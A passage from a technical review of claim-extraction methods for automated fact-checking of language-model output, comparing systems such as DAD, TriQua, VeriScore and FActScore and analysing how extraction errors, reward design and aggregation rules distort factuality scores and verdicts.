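The DAD paper didn't test its system with and without the list of relations. The closest evidence is a comparison of DAD's prompt, which lists the relations, with VeriScore's prompt, both used on Llama 3.1 8B without further training. Across six test settings, DAD's prompt averaged 69.2% and VeriScore's 69.8% on macro-F1, which averages how well the fact-checker recognises supported and unsupported text. Listing the relations may still have preserved more meaning, but it didn't lead to better verdicts overall.

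### Attaching qualifiers to the claim

Liu and colleagues preserve qualifiers by using a format, TriQua, that records them explicitly. TriQua represents a simple claim as a triplet and a more complex one as a triplet with any number of labelled qualifiers. For the sentence about France's population in 2026, the triplet is "France, has population of, 64.5 million", with one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion of overseas departments.

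The table compares this with the other two systems. Its last column supposes that the year is wrong and everything else is right.

| System | Claims from the sentence | What the verifier sees with the figure | Score if the year is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Three triplets | Neither the year nor the exclusion | 2 out of 3 |
| VeriScore | One full sentence | Both | 0 out of 1 |
| TriQua | One triplet with two qualifiers | Both | 2 out of 3 |

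TriQua's verifier reads a triplet and its qualifiers together and marks the parts that are wrong. The score then counts the triplet and each qualifier separately. This is a good solution to the conflict between keeping claims small and keeping their context, because the claim stays whole during verification and is split only for scoring.

However, the partial credit can be too generous. Suppose the source text had wrongly described the 64.5 million as "including overseas departments". The verifier could mark only that qualifier as wrong, and the text would get two points out of three, even though it gives the wrong population for the territory it describes. Separate credit makes sense only if the triplet is still true without the qualifier.

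The extraction prompt requires hedges such as "may" and negations such as "not" to stay in the relation, not in the qualifiers. For reported statements, the speaker becomes the subject and the statement becomes the object. Someone who reads only the triplet can therefore still see that a drug "may cause" headaches, or that the authors "reported" a result.

Conditions and restrictions don't get the same protection. One of the prompt's examples defines a convex function with the triplet "A real-valued function, is called, convex" and puts the geometric condition that makes it convex in a qualifier. Without the qualifier, the triplet is false as a general statement. Similarly, "The drug, had no effect on, systolic pressure" distorts the source unless the qualifier "patients over 70" stays attached. A database that stores TriQua's output therefore has to keep each triplet with its qualifiers.

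TriQua attached at least one qualifier to 44% of claims from the biographies (1,568 of 3,565) and 39% of claims from the LongFact answers (3,912 of 10,032). Two LLM judges checked whether it had used the qualifiers properly. Among claims with qualifiers, Qwen3.5 found misuse in 1.3% of those from the biographies and 2.2% of those from the LongFact answers, while GLM-5 found it in 1.1% and 1.6%.

Misuse includes attaching an unrelated fact, such as Leonardo DiCaprio's date of birth in a claim that he starred in *Inception*, or using a misleading label, such as "role" for the institute on whose behalf someone presented a study. But the judge is instructed not to penalise missing qualifiers. If TriQua had kept the year in the France example and lost the exclusion, the claim would have passed. The misuse rates therefore show that TriQua usually attaches its qualifiers correctly, but they don't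 measure whether it includes all the ones that matter. Its higher entailment rate on LongFact is better evidence that the format preserves meaning.

### Having a model review the list

A reviewer that sees the source text and all the extracted claims can look for omissions as well as unfaithful claims. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, began with cases where a fact-checker judged a text correctly when it was whole but incorrectly after an extractor split it. They sorted the extraction errors into missing context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and altered meaning.

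According to one passage, the success of the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter jet will depend on several factors. FActScore's prompt produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out what the factor affects and which aircraft it concerns. VeriScore's prompt produced no claims about the factors. An entailment filter would probably accept the FActScore claim and could not detect VeriScore's omission, while a reviewer could ask for both to be fixed.

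Hu and colleagues had a model detect and explain errors of these four types, then use the explanations to revise the list. They measured the effect on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the fact-checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts, and is 50% for guessing.

| Dataset | Extractor | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimDecomp (political claims) | VeriScore | 59.37% | 59.91% |
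| ClaimDecomp (political claims) | FActScore | 58.06% | 58.56% |
| FELM (ChatGPT answers) | VeriScore | 67.28% | 68.30% |
| FELM (ChatGPT answers) | FActScore | 57.86% | 66.95% |
| BingChat (Copilot answers) | VeriScore | 54.20% | 55.20% |
| BingChat (Copilot answers) | FActScore | 49.93% | 56.72% |

Accuracy rose in all six cases, but most of the gains are small. FELM has only 184 answers, so one percentage point is roughly two answers. Most of the large gain for FActScore on FELM made up for accuracy lost when its extractor split the answers. The fact-checker scored 65.28% without any splitting and more than seven points lower with FActScore's extractor. Adding the review raised the score to 1.7 points above the result without splitting.

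Better verdicts don't necessarily mean more faithful claims. FActScore's extractor tends to produce redundant and trivial claims, and the fact-checker combined the scores for all the claims with a harmonic mean, which a single low score can pull down sharply. Deleting a few of these claims could therefore improve the verdict without making the others more accurate. The choice of models may also have helped, because Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect errors and the weaker GPT-4o-mini to write the original claims.

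### Repairing claims by rule

A model can also damage a list of claims while revising it, so Tran and colleagues' CREDENCE applies fixed rules first and uses a language model only if problems remain. A parser analyses the grammar of each claim to find boundaries between clauses. It flags two full clauses joined by a word such as "and", an adverbial clause such as one beginning with "because", and a relative clause with its own subject. The repair program splits the claim at the highest boundary in its grammatical structure, adds missing names and figures, and deletes near-duplicates.

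Tran and colleagues prove two results about these rules, on the assumption that the parser never makes a mistake. Let $\nu(c)$ be the number of boundaries in claim $c$, and let $R(C)$ be the list after one round of repair on list $C$. The total number of boundaries never increases:

$$n(C)=\sum_{c\in C}\nu(c),\qquad n(R(C))\le n(C)$$

This is because a split removes one boundary and divides the others between the two new claims. The second result is that the process must stop. If the original list has $k_0$ boundaries and $d_0$ pairs of duplicates, repair takes at most $k_0+d_0$ rounds, because each active round removes at least one boundary or duplicate pair and creates no new ones.

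The guarantee covers only the number of boundaries, so the share of compound claims (those with at least one boundary) can still rise. Suppose a list has two claims, one with three boundaries and one with none. If the program splits the first claim in the middle, each half may still contain one boundary. The number of boundaries then falls from three to two, but the share of compound claims rises from 50% (one of two) to 67% (two of three). In tests, the share rose temporarily in 3 of 100 examples.

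More importantly, the proof concerns grammar, not meaning. One of the paper's examples is "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline." Splitting it into one claim about the crash and another about the website removes the boundary but loses the causal link. The same rule would split "The drug is safe if patients take it with food" and leave the claim "The drug is safe". CREDENCE's rules treat clauses that express causes and conditions as faults to remove, whereas DAD's prompt includes instructions to preserve this information.

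Adding missing figures can do similar harm. The program adds a missing figure to the claim whose embedding is closest to the relevant part of the source. If "over 70" were missing from the blood pressure claims, the closest claim might be the one about the fall of 4 mmHg. Adding the age to that claim would reverse the finding for older patients, even though the score for preserving names and figures would improve.

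The only thing Tran and colleagues prove about repair by a language model is that it can make a list of claims worse. Their counterexample starts with the source "The bridge collapsed" and a list containing that one claim, which needs no repair. A model asked to elaborate may return "The bridge collapsed and the road was blocked". The share of compound claims rises from 0% to 100%, and the new claim adds a fact that isn't in the source.

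This shows that the problem is possible, not that it is common. In tests on 100 social-media-style sentences, about 4% of the model's repairs increased the share of compound claims. On average, though, model repair worked better than the rules, as these results for Qwen3-8B on the same sentences show:

| Repair method | Compound claims | Names and figures preserved | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
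| None | 8.7% | 96.8% | 19.8 |
| Rules | 4.0% | 96.8% | 20.1 |
| Language model | 2.6% | 99.9% | 36.1 |
| Rules, then model if needed | 2.2% | 99.9% | 26.5 |

Applying the rules first saves time because the program skips the model when the rules fix everything. The program also allows only one model call per sentence, which limits the damage. The test favours the rules because Tran and colleagues built its sentences with the same kind of joining words that the rules detect. None of the columns measures whether the repaired claims follow from the source.

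### Training an extractor

The methods described so far leave the extraction model unchanged. DAD also trains its model, in two stages. In the first, a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote claims for thousands of sentences, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate about 13,700 of these examples. In the second, the small model wrote eight lists of claims for each sentence, and an automatic reward function scored each list. Training then made the model more likely to write lists like those that scored above average.

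The reward is the sum of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$R=r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{verifier}}+r_{\text{checklist}}$$

The format score checks that a program can read the output. The verifier score compares the fact-checker's result with a human label, $\ell$, which is 1 if Wikipedia supports the original sentence and 0 if it doesn't. If the verifier gives the $m$ claims probabilities $p_1,\ldots,p_m$ of being supported, then

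$$\bar p=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}p_i\Big)^{1/m},\qquad r_{\text{verifier}}=1-(\bar p-\ell)^2$$

For the checklist, a larger Llama model grades each claim separately. A claim that isn't a single verifiable statement gets zero. Otherwise, 40% of its score depends on whether someone could use it to find the right evidence, 30% on clear references, 15% on keeping necessary qualifiers and 15% on not adding anything to the source. The list's score is the geometric mean of its claims' scores.

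### Does the reward favour claims that are easy to verify?

The extractor can raise its verifier score by leaving out a difficult claim. Suppose the label is 1 and the extractor returns three faithful claims, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 because the search found little evidence for the last one. Then $\bar p$ is 0.62 and the verifier score is 0.86. Without the third claim, the score rises to 0.99. The omission doesn't lower the checklist score, because the checklist applies only to the claims that are present. Magomere and colleagues include coverage among the five properties that a good list should have, but no part of the reward measures it.

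An invented claim can even raise the reward. Suppose Wikipedia doesn't support the sentence, and three faithful claims have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The verifier score is 0.81. Adding an invented claim with a probability of 0.1 raises it to 0.91, because the sentence looks more clearly false. If the invented claim fails only the checklist item on additions, the checklist score falls from 1 to 0.96, so the total reward still rises. The model doesn't see the label, and the same claim would lower its reward on a supported sentence. The model would therefore benefit from inventing claims only if it learned to guess which sentences were false.

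Experiments with different parts of the training show that the verifier score changes how the model extracts claims. The PerplexityAI sentences come from biographies like those used in training, while FELM covers more varied subjects.

| Training | PerplexityAI: macro-F1 | PerplexityAI: claims per text | FELM: macro-F1 | FELM: claims per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 67.5% | 2.00 | 68.6% | 5.05 |
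| Format and verifier scores only | 72.7% | 1.49 | 64.9% | 3.40 |
| Examples from the large model only | 71.6% | 2.28 | 66.4% | 5.01 |
| Examples, then format and verifier scores | 71.7% | 2.03 | 66.1% | 4.43 |
| Examples, then format and checklist scores | 69.9% | 2.28 | 67.5% | 4.97 |
| Examples, then all three scores | 73.2% | 2.36 | 67.2% | 5.22 |

With only the format and verifier scores, the model wrote a quarter fewer claims on the biographies and a third fewer on FELM. Verdicts improved on the biographies and got worse on FELM. The counts don't show whether the model dropped information or combined it into longer claims. Adding the large model's examples and the checklist brought the number of claims back up, but the fully trained model still did worse on FELM than the untrained one.

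Full training raised the average macro-F1 across the six test settings from 69.2% to 71.8%. This is slightly above the 71.1% that Llama 3.1 405B, a model about fifty times larger, achieved with the same prompt. The gains partly carried over to a verifier not used in training. With that verifier, the trained extractor had a higher macro-F1 than the untrained one in five of the six settings, which suggests that the gains do not depend entirely on the verifier used in training.

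The human evaluation is more relevant to meaning. Three of the paper's authors graded the output of four systems on 25 answers, a total of 429 sentences, without being told which system had produced which claims. DAD matched FActScore and VeriScore on completeness and beat the 405B model on most of the five qualities. FActScore's extractor scored almost zero for avoiding repetition.

This is encouraging, but the graders agreed least on faithfulness and completeness, the qualities that matter most here. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.5 for both, compared with 0.9 for repetition. The graders may also have recognised FActScore's claims, since few other systems produce statements such as "July is a month". They didn't grade the version trained only on the format and verifier scores, so the evaluation can't show whether its shorter lists had lost information.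 Comparing that version's claims with the source sentences would be the most direct test of whether the verifier score rewards omission.

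## How extraction errors affect factuality scores and verdicts

An extraction error can change what the verifier checks, how many claims count toward the score, or both. For example, a sentence from Wanner and colleagues calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher, but he was English and not a food critic. The table shows what an error-free verifier would conclude from different lists of claims extracted from this sentence.

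| What the extractor does | Share of claims supported | Are all claims supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the four faithful claims | 2 of 4 (50%) | No |
| Omits "French" | 2 of 3 (67%) | No |
| Omits "French" and "food critic" | 2 of 2 (100%) | Yes |
| Changes "French" to "English" | 3 of 4 (75%) | No |
| Adds that he was an engineer (true, but not in the sentence) | 3 of 5 (60%) | No |
| Adds that he was a dancer (false, and not in the sentence) | 2 of 5 (40%) | No |

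Four of the five errors raise the score because half of the sentence is false and extraction errors can hide the false part. Extraction errors can lower the score of an entirely true sentence but cannot raise it. For example, suppose a text correctly reports that a drug had no effect in patients over 70. If the extractor drops the age limit, the verifier will find evidence that the drug works in younger people and mark the accurate text as wrong.

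In an extreme case reported by Hu and colleagues, the source text said that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, but the extractor returned four claims saying they did not. All four claims are true, so a completely false text would get a perfect factuality score.

Omissions don't necessarily bias an average. Suppose the extractor returns a share $c$ of a text's claims, evidence supports a share $p_k$ of those, and it would have supported a share $p_m$ of the missing ones. The reported score is $p_k$, which differs from the true score by

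$$p_k-\big[c\,p_k+(1-c)\,p_m\big]=(1-c)(p_k-p_m)$$

Missing claims don't change the factuality score if they are as accurate as the extracted ones. But an extractor that tends to skip complicated or vague sentences may be skipping the less accurate claims. VeriScore captured about 56% of the verifiable elements in the Copilot answers. If 90% of those elements and 70% of the rest were true, its score would be 90%, but the correct figure would be 81%.

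### Averages and stricter rules

FActScore reports the share of claims that are supported, but many fact-checkers need a single verdict on the whole text. The simplest rule is that a text passes only if every claim is supported. Under this rule, leaving out a claim can change the verdict only from fail to pass, and adding one can change it only from pass to fail.

The rule also magnifies the verifier's own mistakes. If the verifier wrongly rejects a share $e$ of true claims and its mistakes are independent, an accurate text with $n$ claims passes with probability

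$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e$ at 5%, an accurate text passes 60% of the time if the extractor splits it into 10 claims and 28% of the time if it splits it into 25. The average would be about 95% in both cases. Finer splitting therefore makes an accurate text less likely to pass the strict rule, even when every claim is faithful.

Hu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the verifier's scores for a text's claims and count the text as supported if the result is above 0.5. If nine claims score 0.9 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.82, but the harmonic mean is only 0.33, so the text fails. Adding 12 more claims that score 0.9, even trivial ones, would raise the harmonic mean to 0.51, and the text would pass.

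### One set of biographies, several FActScores

Wanner and colleagues calculated FActScores for the same biographies with different extraction methods, keeping the evidence and the verifier the same. The table shows the scores for four of the methods as percentages, both averaged over 12 language models and for four models separately.

| Extraction method | Average | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Alpaca 65B | InstructGPT |
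|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 35.3 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 46.9 | 43.6 |
| Claim-Split | 33.0 | 54.8 | 51.4 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 33.0 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| PredPatt | 24.1 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 36.5 | 31.5 |

PredPatt, the grammar-based tool, is the outlier, probably because Wikipedia rarely supports claims such as "Rights are civil". The prompt-based methods differ by only about two points on average, but that is enough to affect close comparisons. Alpaca 65B scores 3.3 points higher than InstructGPT with FActScore's prompt, but slightly lower with Claim-Split. With PredPatt, GPT-4 ranks below ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B.

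Wanner and colleagues recommend trusting the factuality score from the best extraction method, which they identify mainly by DecompScore, their count of supported claims. This criterion would favour their own prompt. But Claim-Split gives the same average factuality score as that prompt with fewer than half as many claims, so the score doesn't simply rise or fall with the number of claims.

Part of the difference may come from FActScore's penalty for short texts rather than from any change in meaning. A text looks shorter when a method extracts fewer claims from it, and Claim-Split extracted about 11 claims from an average Alpaca 65B biography, compared with 17 for FActScore's prompt. When Wanner and colleagues removed unfaithful claims and recalculated, Alpaca 65B's score with Claim-Split rose from 42.8 to 47.0, although the filter had removed only about 0.6% of the claims. Removing so few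 could raise the score by about one point at most, so something else in the calculation must have changed, perhaps the length penalty. This weakens the case that scores generally rose after filtering because unfaithful claims had been lowering them.

### Repeated and trivial claims

Suppose a biography makes ten claims and four are true, so it scores 40%. If the extractor adds ten true but obvious claims, such as "She is a person" and "She had a career", the score rises to 70%. A chatbot could raise its score in the same way by adding obvious sentences to the biography.

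Core, a method that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, selects which claims to count. As Hu and colleagues describe it, Core uses mutual information to keep only a key set of claims. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, borrow its measure, which compares each claim with a set $H$ of bland statements that fit almost any subject, such as "[topic] is a person" or "[topic] exists". A model estimates the probability $P(c\mid h)$ that a bland statement $h$ entails the claim $c$. The claim's information content is then roughly

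$$-\log\max_{h\in H}P(c\mid h)$$

By this measure, "Kruger was a religious man" contains more information than "Kruger was a man". Selecting informative claims should make padding a much less effective way to raise a factuality score. It doesn't make the claims more faithful, though, because an invented date would also look informative.

Liu and colleagues handle repetition more simply in TriQua by counting identical pieces once. For example, TriQua may extract two claims that mention Corinthians from a sentence about two trophies Ronaldo won there. Without the correction, the club would count twice. Removing duplicates brought TriQua's scores for ChatGPT biographies only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points closer to human scores with each of the five models tested. Exact repetition therefore seems to be a small problem for TriQua, though it could matter more for an extractor such as FActScore's,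 which often restates a claim with one more detail.

### Does splitting improve verdicts?

Hu and colleagues tested this on four datasets: 382 Wikipedia claims from WiCE, 400 political claims from ClaimDecomp, 184 ChatGPT answers from FELM and 396 Copilot answers from BingChat. GPT-4o-mini split each text using the prompts from VeriScore, Claim-Split and FActScore. Three verifiers then judged the split texts: AlignScore, a small classifier; MiniCheck, a larger model trained for fact-checking; and GPT-4o-mini. Each verifier also judged the unsplit texts. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

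| Dataset | Verifier | Whole text | VeriScore | Claim-Split | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| ClaimDecomp | MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| ClaimDecomp | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
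| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| BingChat | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| BingChat | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| BingChat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Splitting helped AlignScore in 11 of 12 cases, MiniCheck in 3 of 12 and GPT-4o-mini in 3 of 9. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and tends to hurt strong ones. The pattern is fairly clear, but AlignScore scored close to chance on every dataset, so its score had little room to fall. Its largest gain on WiCE was about two points, which is smaller than the sampling error of about three points for 382 claims.

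MiniCheck's loss on WiCE is larger and easier to explain. The published rates imply that it accepted 81 of the 111 supported claims when it checked them whole, but only 59 after FActScore's prompt had split them. After splitting, it was also slightly better at rejecting unsupported claims. Both changes are what one would expect if a single doubtful piece can cause a whole claim to be rejected.

In the BingChat results, the verdicts depended heavily on the verifier. FActScore's prompt produced about 58 claims per answer. Given the same claims, MiniCheck accepted 87% of the accurate answers and GPT-4o-mini accepted 17%, and both performed close to chance overall. No measure of the claims' faithfulness could have predicted this difference.

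### Four kinds of extraction error

The table gives an example of each of the four kinds of extraction error that Hu and colleagues identified:

| Error | Source text | What the extractor returned |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted context | France cancelled visas and deported people because of Imran Khan's criticism of Emmanuel Macron | The cancellations and deportations, without the cause |
| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882 | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" |
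| Over-decomposition | North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean | One claim for each continent |
| Altered meaning | Marcos and Rizal founded the World Bank | Marcos and Rizal did not found it |

Hu and colleagues count the claim that Europe surrounds the Arctic Ocean as both over-decomposition and altered meaning, because it is too small a piece of the original and also false. Over-decomposition also includes repeating claims, which can waste searches and distort a score even if every claim is faithful.

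Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check for these errors in claims extracted with the FActScore and VeriScore prompts. Over-decomposition was common with both prompts, but much more common with FActScore's, which is designed to produce the smallest possible claims. VeriScore's prompt omitted context more often because it is designed to extract verifiable claims and can drop the details around them. FActScore's prompt also produced more ambiguous claims from short texts than from long answers, probably because splitting an already short sentence leaves little to identify each claim's subject. These comparisons are rough, since people agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 83% of a sample of 100 lists.

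### The trade-off between simpler claims and more noise

Hu and colleagues explain their mixed results with a simple model. Let $A(k)$ be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$. The whole text has complexity $k_o$ and the average claim has a lower complexity, $k_d$. Let $e_r$ be the chance that bad search results spoil a single check, and let $E$ be the combined chance that extraction errors or bad search results spoil the verdict after splitting. The two accuracies are

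$$A_{\text{whole}}=A(k_o)(1-e_r)\qquad A_{\text{split}}=A(k_d)(1-E)$$

so splitting helps if

$$\frac{A(k_d)}{A(k_o)}>\frac{1-e_r}{1-E}$$

If $e_r$ is 5% and $E$ is 15%, the verifier must be at least 12% more accurate on the small claims for splitting to break even. A weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 55% to 75% gains from splitting, while a strong one whose accuracy rises from 80% to 84% loses. Hu and colleagues didn't measure $e_r$ or $E$, so the model explains the pattern but can't be used to predict when splitting will help. It also equates accuracy on one claim with accuracy on the whole text, which omits the effect of the aggregation rule.

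One experiment changed the length of the input to test whether length affects how much splitting helps. Adding the preceding sentences to each WiCE claim lowered MiniCheck's accuracy on whole texts from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting then helped by up to one point. This is weak support because the longer texts kept their original labels, even though the added sentences might contain unsupported information. Shortening the FELM answers had the opposite effect, and all three extraction prompts made MiniCheck less accurate.

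In a third, more informative experiment, Hu and colleagues took groups of one to nine sentences from the Copilot answers and told GPT-4o to split each group into an exact number of claims. For single sentences, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell steadily from 0.94 with no splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For groups of nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of claims was never higher than the number of sentences, which suggests splitting text much more coarsely than FActScore does, although coarser claims make it harder to find the error.

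### Direct checking with stronger verifiers

A verifier may not need an extractor if it can check several facts at once. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes verifiers trained to do this on synthetic examples in which the evidence for each fact was spread over several sentences. The 770-million-parameter version matched GPT-4 on a collection of ten datasets without splitting sentences into claims. Skipping that step also saves a lot of computation, because a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 small facts, and checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 separate judgments.

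Newer models give the same overall result. Liu and colleagues tested five of them on ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 short claims with the evidence supplied. A split claim counted as supported only if all its parts were. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| Model | Whole claim | TriQua | VeriScore | RefChecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (744 billion parameters) | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | 86.2 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 |
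| Qwen3.5 (122 billion) | 87.6 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3.5 (35 billion) | 86.2 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 78.4 |

Checking the whole claim worked best with every model, though TriQua almost matched it with the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The test favours whole-claim checking because the claims are short and the verifier doesn't have to search for evidence. When answers are long and the verifier has to search the web, it might find better evidence by searching for smaller claims.

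Liu and colleagues manually reviewed 50 disagreements from the 122-billion-parameter model in which the dataset's label and the direct check were "supported" but TriQua's verdict was "not supported". In 23 cases, the original claim contained an overstatement or other flaw that the label and the direct check had missed, so TriQua lost points for detecting a real flaw. In 20, TriQua's verifier was wrong or too strict. Only four came from a mistake in splitting or representing the claim, and the other three involved flaws in the evidence or unsuitable inputs. Because the review covered only one type of disagreement, these proportions don't apply to all of TriQua's errors.

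### Giving each claim its own evidence

The verifier also needs the right evidence for each claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. They used FActScore's approach to split 399 rumours into 1,169 claims and reviewed the claims by hand. Annotators then labelled each claim true, false or unverified and marked the passages that justified the label. Qwen3-14B judged whether each rumour was true or false using different combinations of this material.

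| What Qwen3-14B received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Claims, with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| The same, plus the correct label for each claim | 0.587 |
| Claims, each with its own matched evidence | 0.549 |
| The same, plus the correct label for each claim | 0.627 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting rumours into claims helps when the evidence matches each claim and the labels are reliable. Reliable labels are essential. With matched evidence but no labels, the result was lower than for whole rumours, although balanced accuracy was slightly higher (0.622 against 0.607). The correct labels also reveal much of the answer, since a rumour with a false part is likely to be false.

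A real system has to predict the labels. When Qwen3-14B predicted them, macro-F1 with matched evidence was 0.596. This is promising, but the test set was smaller, the score varied between runs, and people had selected the matching passages. With repeated evidence, macro-F1 was 0.434, far below the result with no labels, so wrong labels can be worse than none. Splitting without labels or matched evidence made no significant difference on one other dataset and lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on another.

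### Fitting the size of claims to the verifier

Lu and colleagues argue that no single claim size suits every verifier. They measure size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a claim, so a claim with one fact has size 0 and a claim with four has size 2. They call this measure "atomicity", though a higher value means a less atomic claim. When given retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B had the highest confidence on claims of size 0, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking had the highest confidence on claims of size 2.

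Their method, dynamic decomposition, splits a text gradually. A small neural network looks at the current list and decides whether to split a claim in two or leave it alone. During training, the network earns a reward if the verifier becomes more confident, where confidence is

$$\big|P(\text{true})-P(\text{false})\big|$$

Dynamic decomposition's accuracy was on average 0.12 higher than that of four fixed prompts on PerplexityAI claims with two or four facts, but it was often less accurate on ChatGPT claims. For four-fact ChatGPT claims with retrieved evidence, its accuracy was 0.65, while the fixed prompts scored between 0.81 and 0.89.

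Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the ChatGPT claims being harder to verify. Another possibility is that dynamic decomposition accepts more claims. Their rule counts a claim as true only if all its parts are true, so the fixed prompts may reject almost every claim. Several of these prompts have the same accuracy on four-fact claims, 0.835 for ChatGPT and 0.392 for PerplexityAI, as would happen if they rejected every claim and those were the shares of false claims. A system that accepts more claims would then do better on PerplexityAI and worse on ChatGPT.

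Like the verifier score used to train DAD, this reward can favour omissions. If splitting a claim loses a detail that was lowering the verifier's confidence, that confidence goes up and the network learns to make that split again.

### Why verdicts can't replace a faithfulness test

Gains from changing the extractor are as hard to interpret as those from reviewing a list of claims. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the extractor, balanced accuracy on the political claims rose in six of nine comparisons. The accuracy figures don't show whether Llama extracted better claims or made mistakes that happened to lead the verifiers to correct verdicts.

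More faithful claims don't guarantee better verdicts, either. On the ChatGPT biographies, Liu and colleagues' judges rated as faithful more than 99% of the claims from TriQua, VeriScore and RefChecker. Yet with the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the three systems' factuality scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8 to 9 percentage points per biography. If fewer than 1% of the claims are unfaithful, they can account for only about one of those points. The rest must have other causes, such as omissions, poor evidence, the verifier's mistakes and different ways of counting.

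Extraction errors can also cancel out in the factuality score. Suppose an extractor returns 100 claims, turning five false statements into true claims by dropping the incorrect details and five true statements into false claims by dropping conditions. The score is still correct, but ten verdicts are wrong. This may not matter for comparing chatbots, but someone using the verdicts to correct the text would change five accurate statements and miss five errors.

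A direct test would change only the claims and keep the text, evidence and verifier the same. One run would use the extractor's list, and the other would use a list that people had corrected against the source. Researchers would then count how many verdicts changed in each direction. VeriFact's annotators came close to this when they restored missing context to SAFE's claims, but they worked only on answers that SAFE had handled badly.
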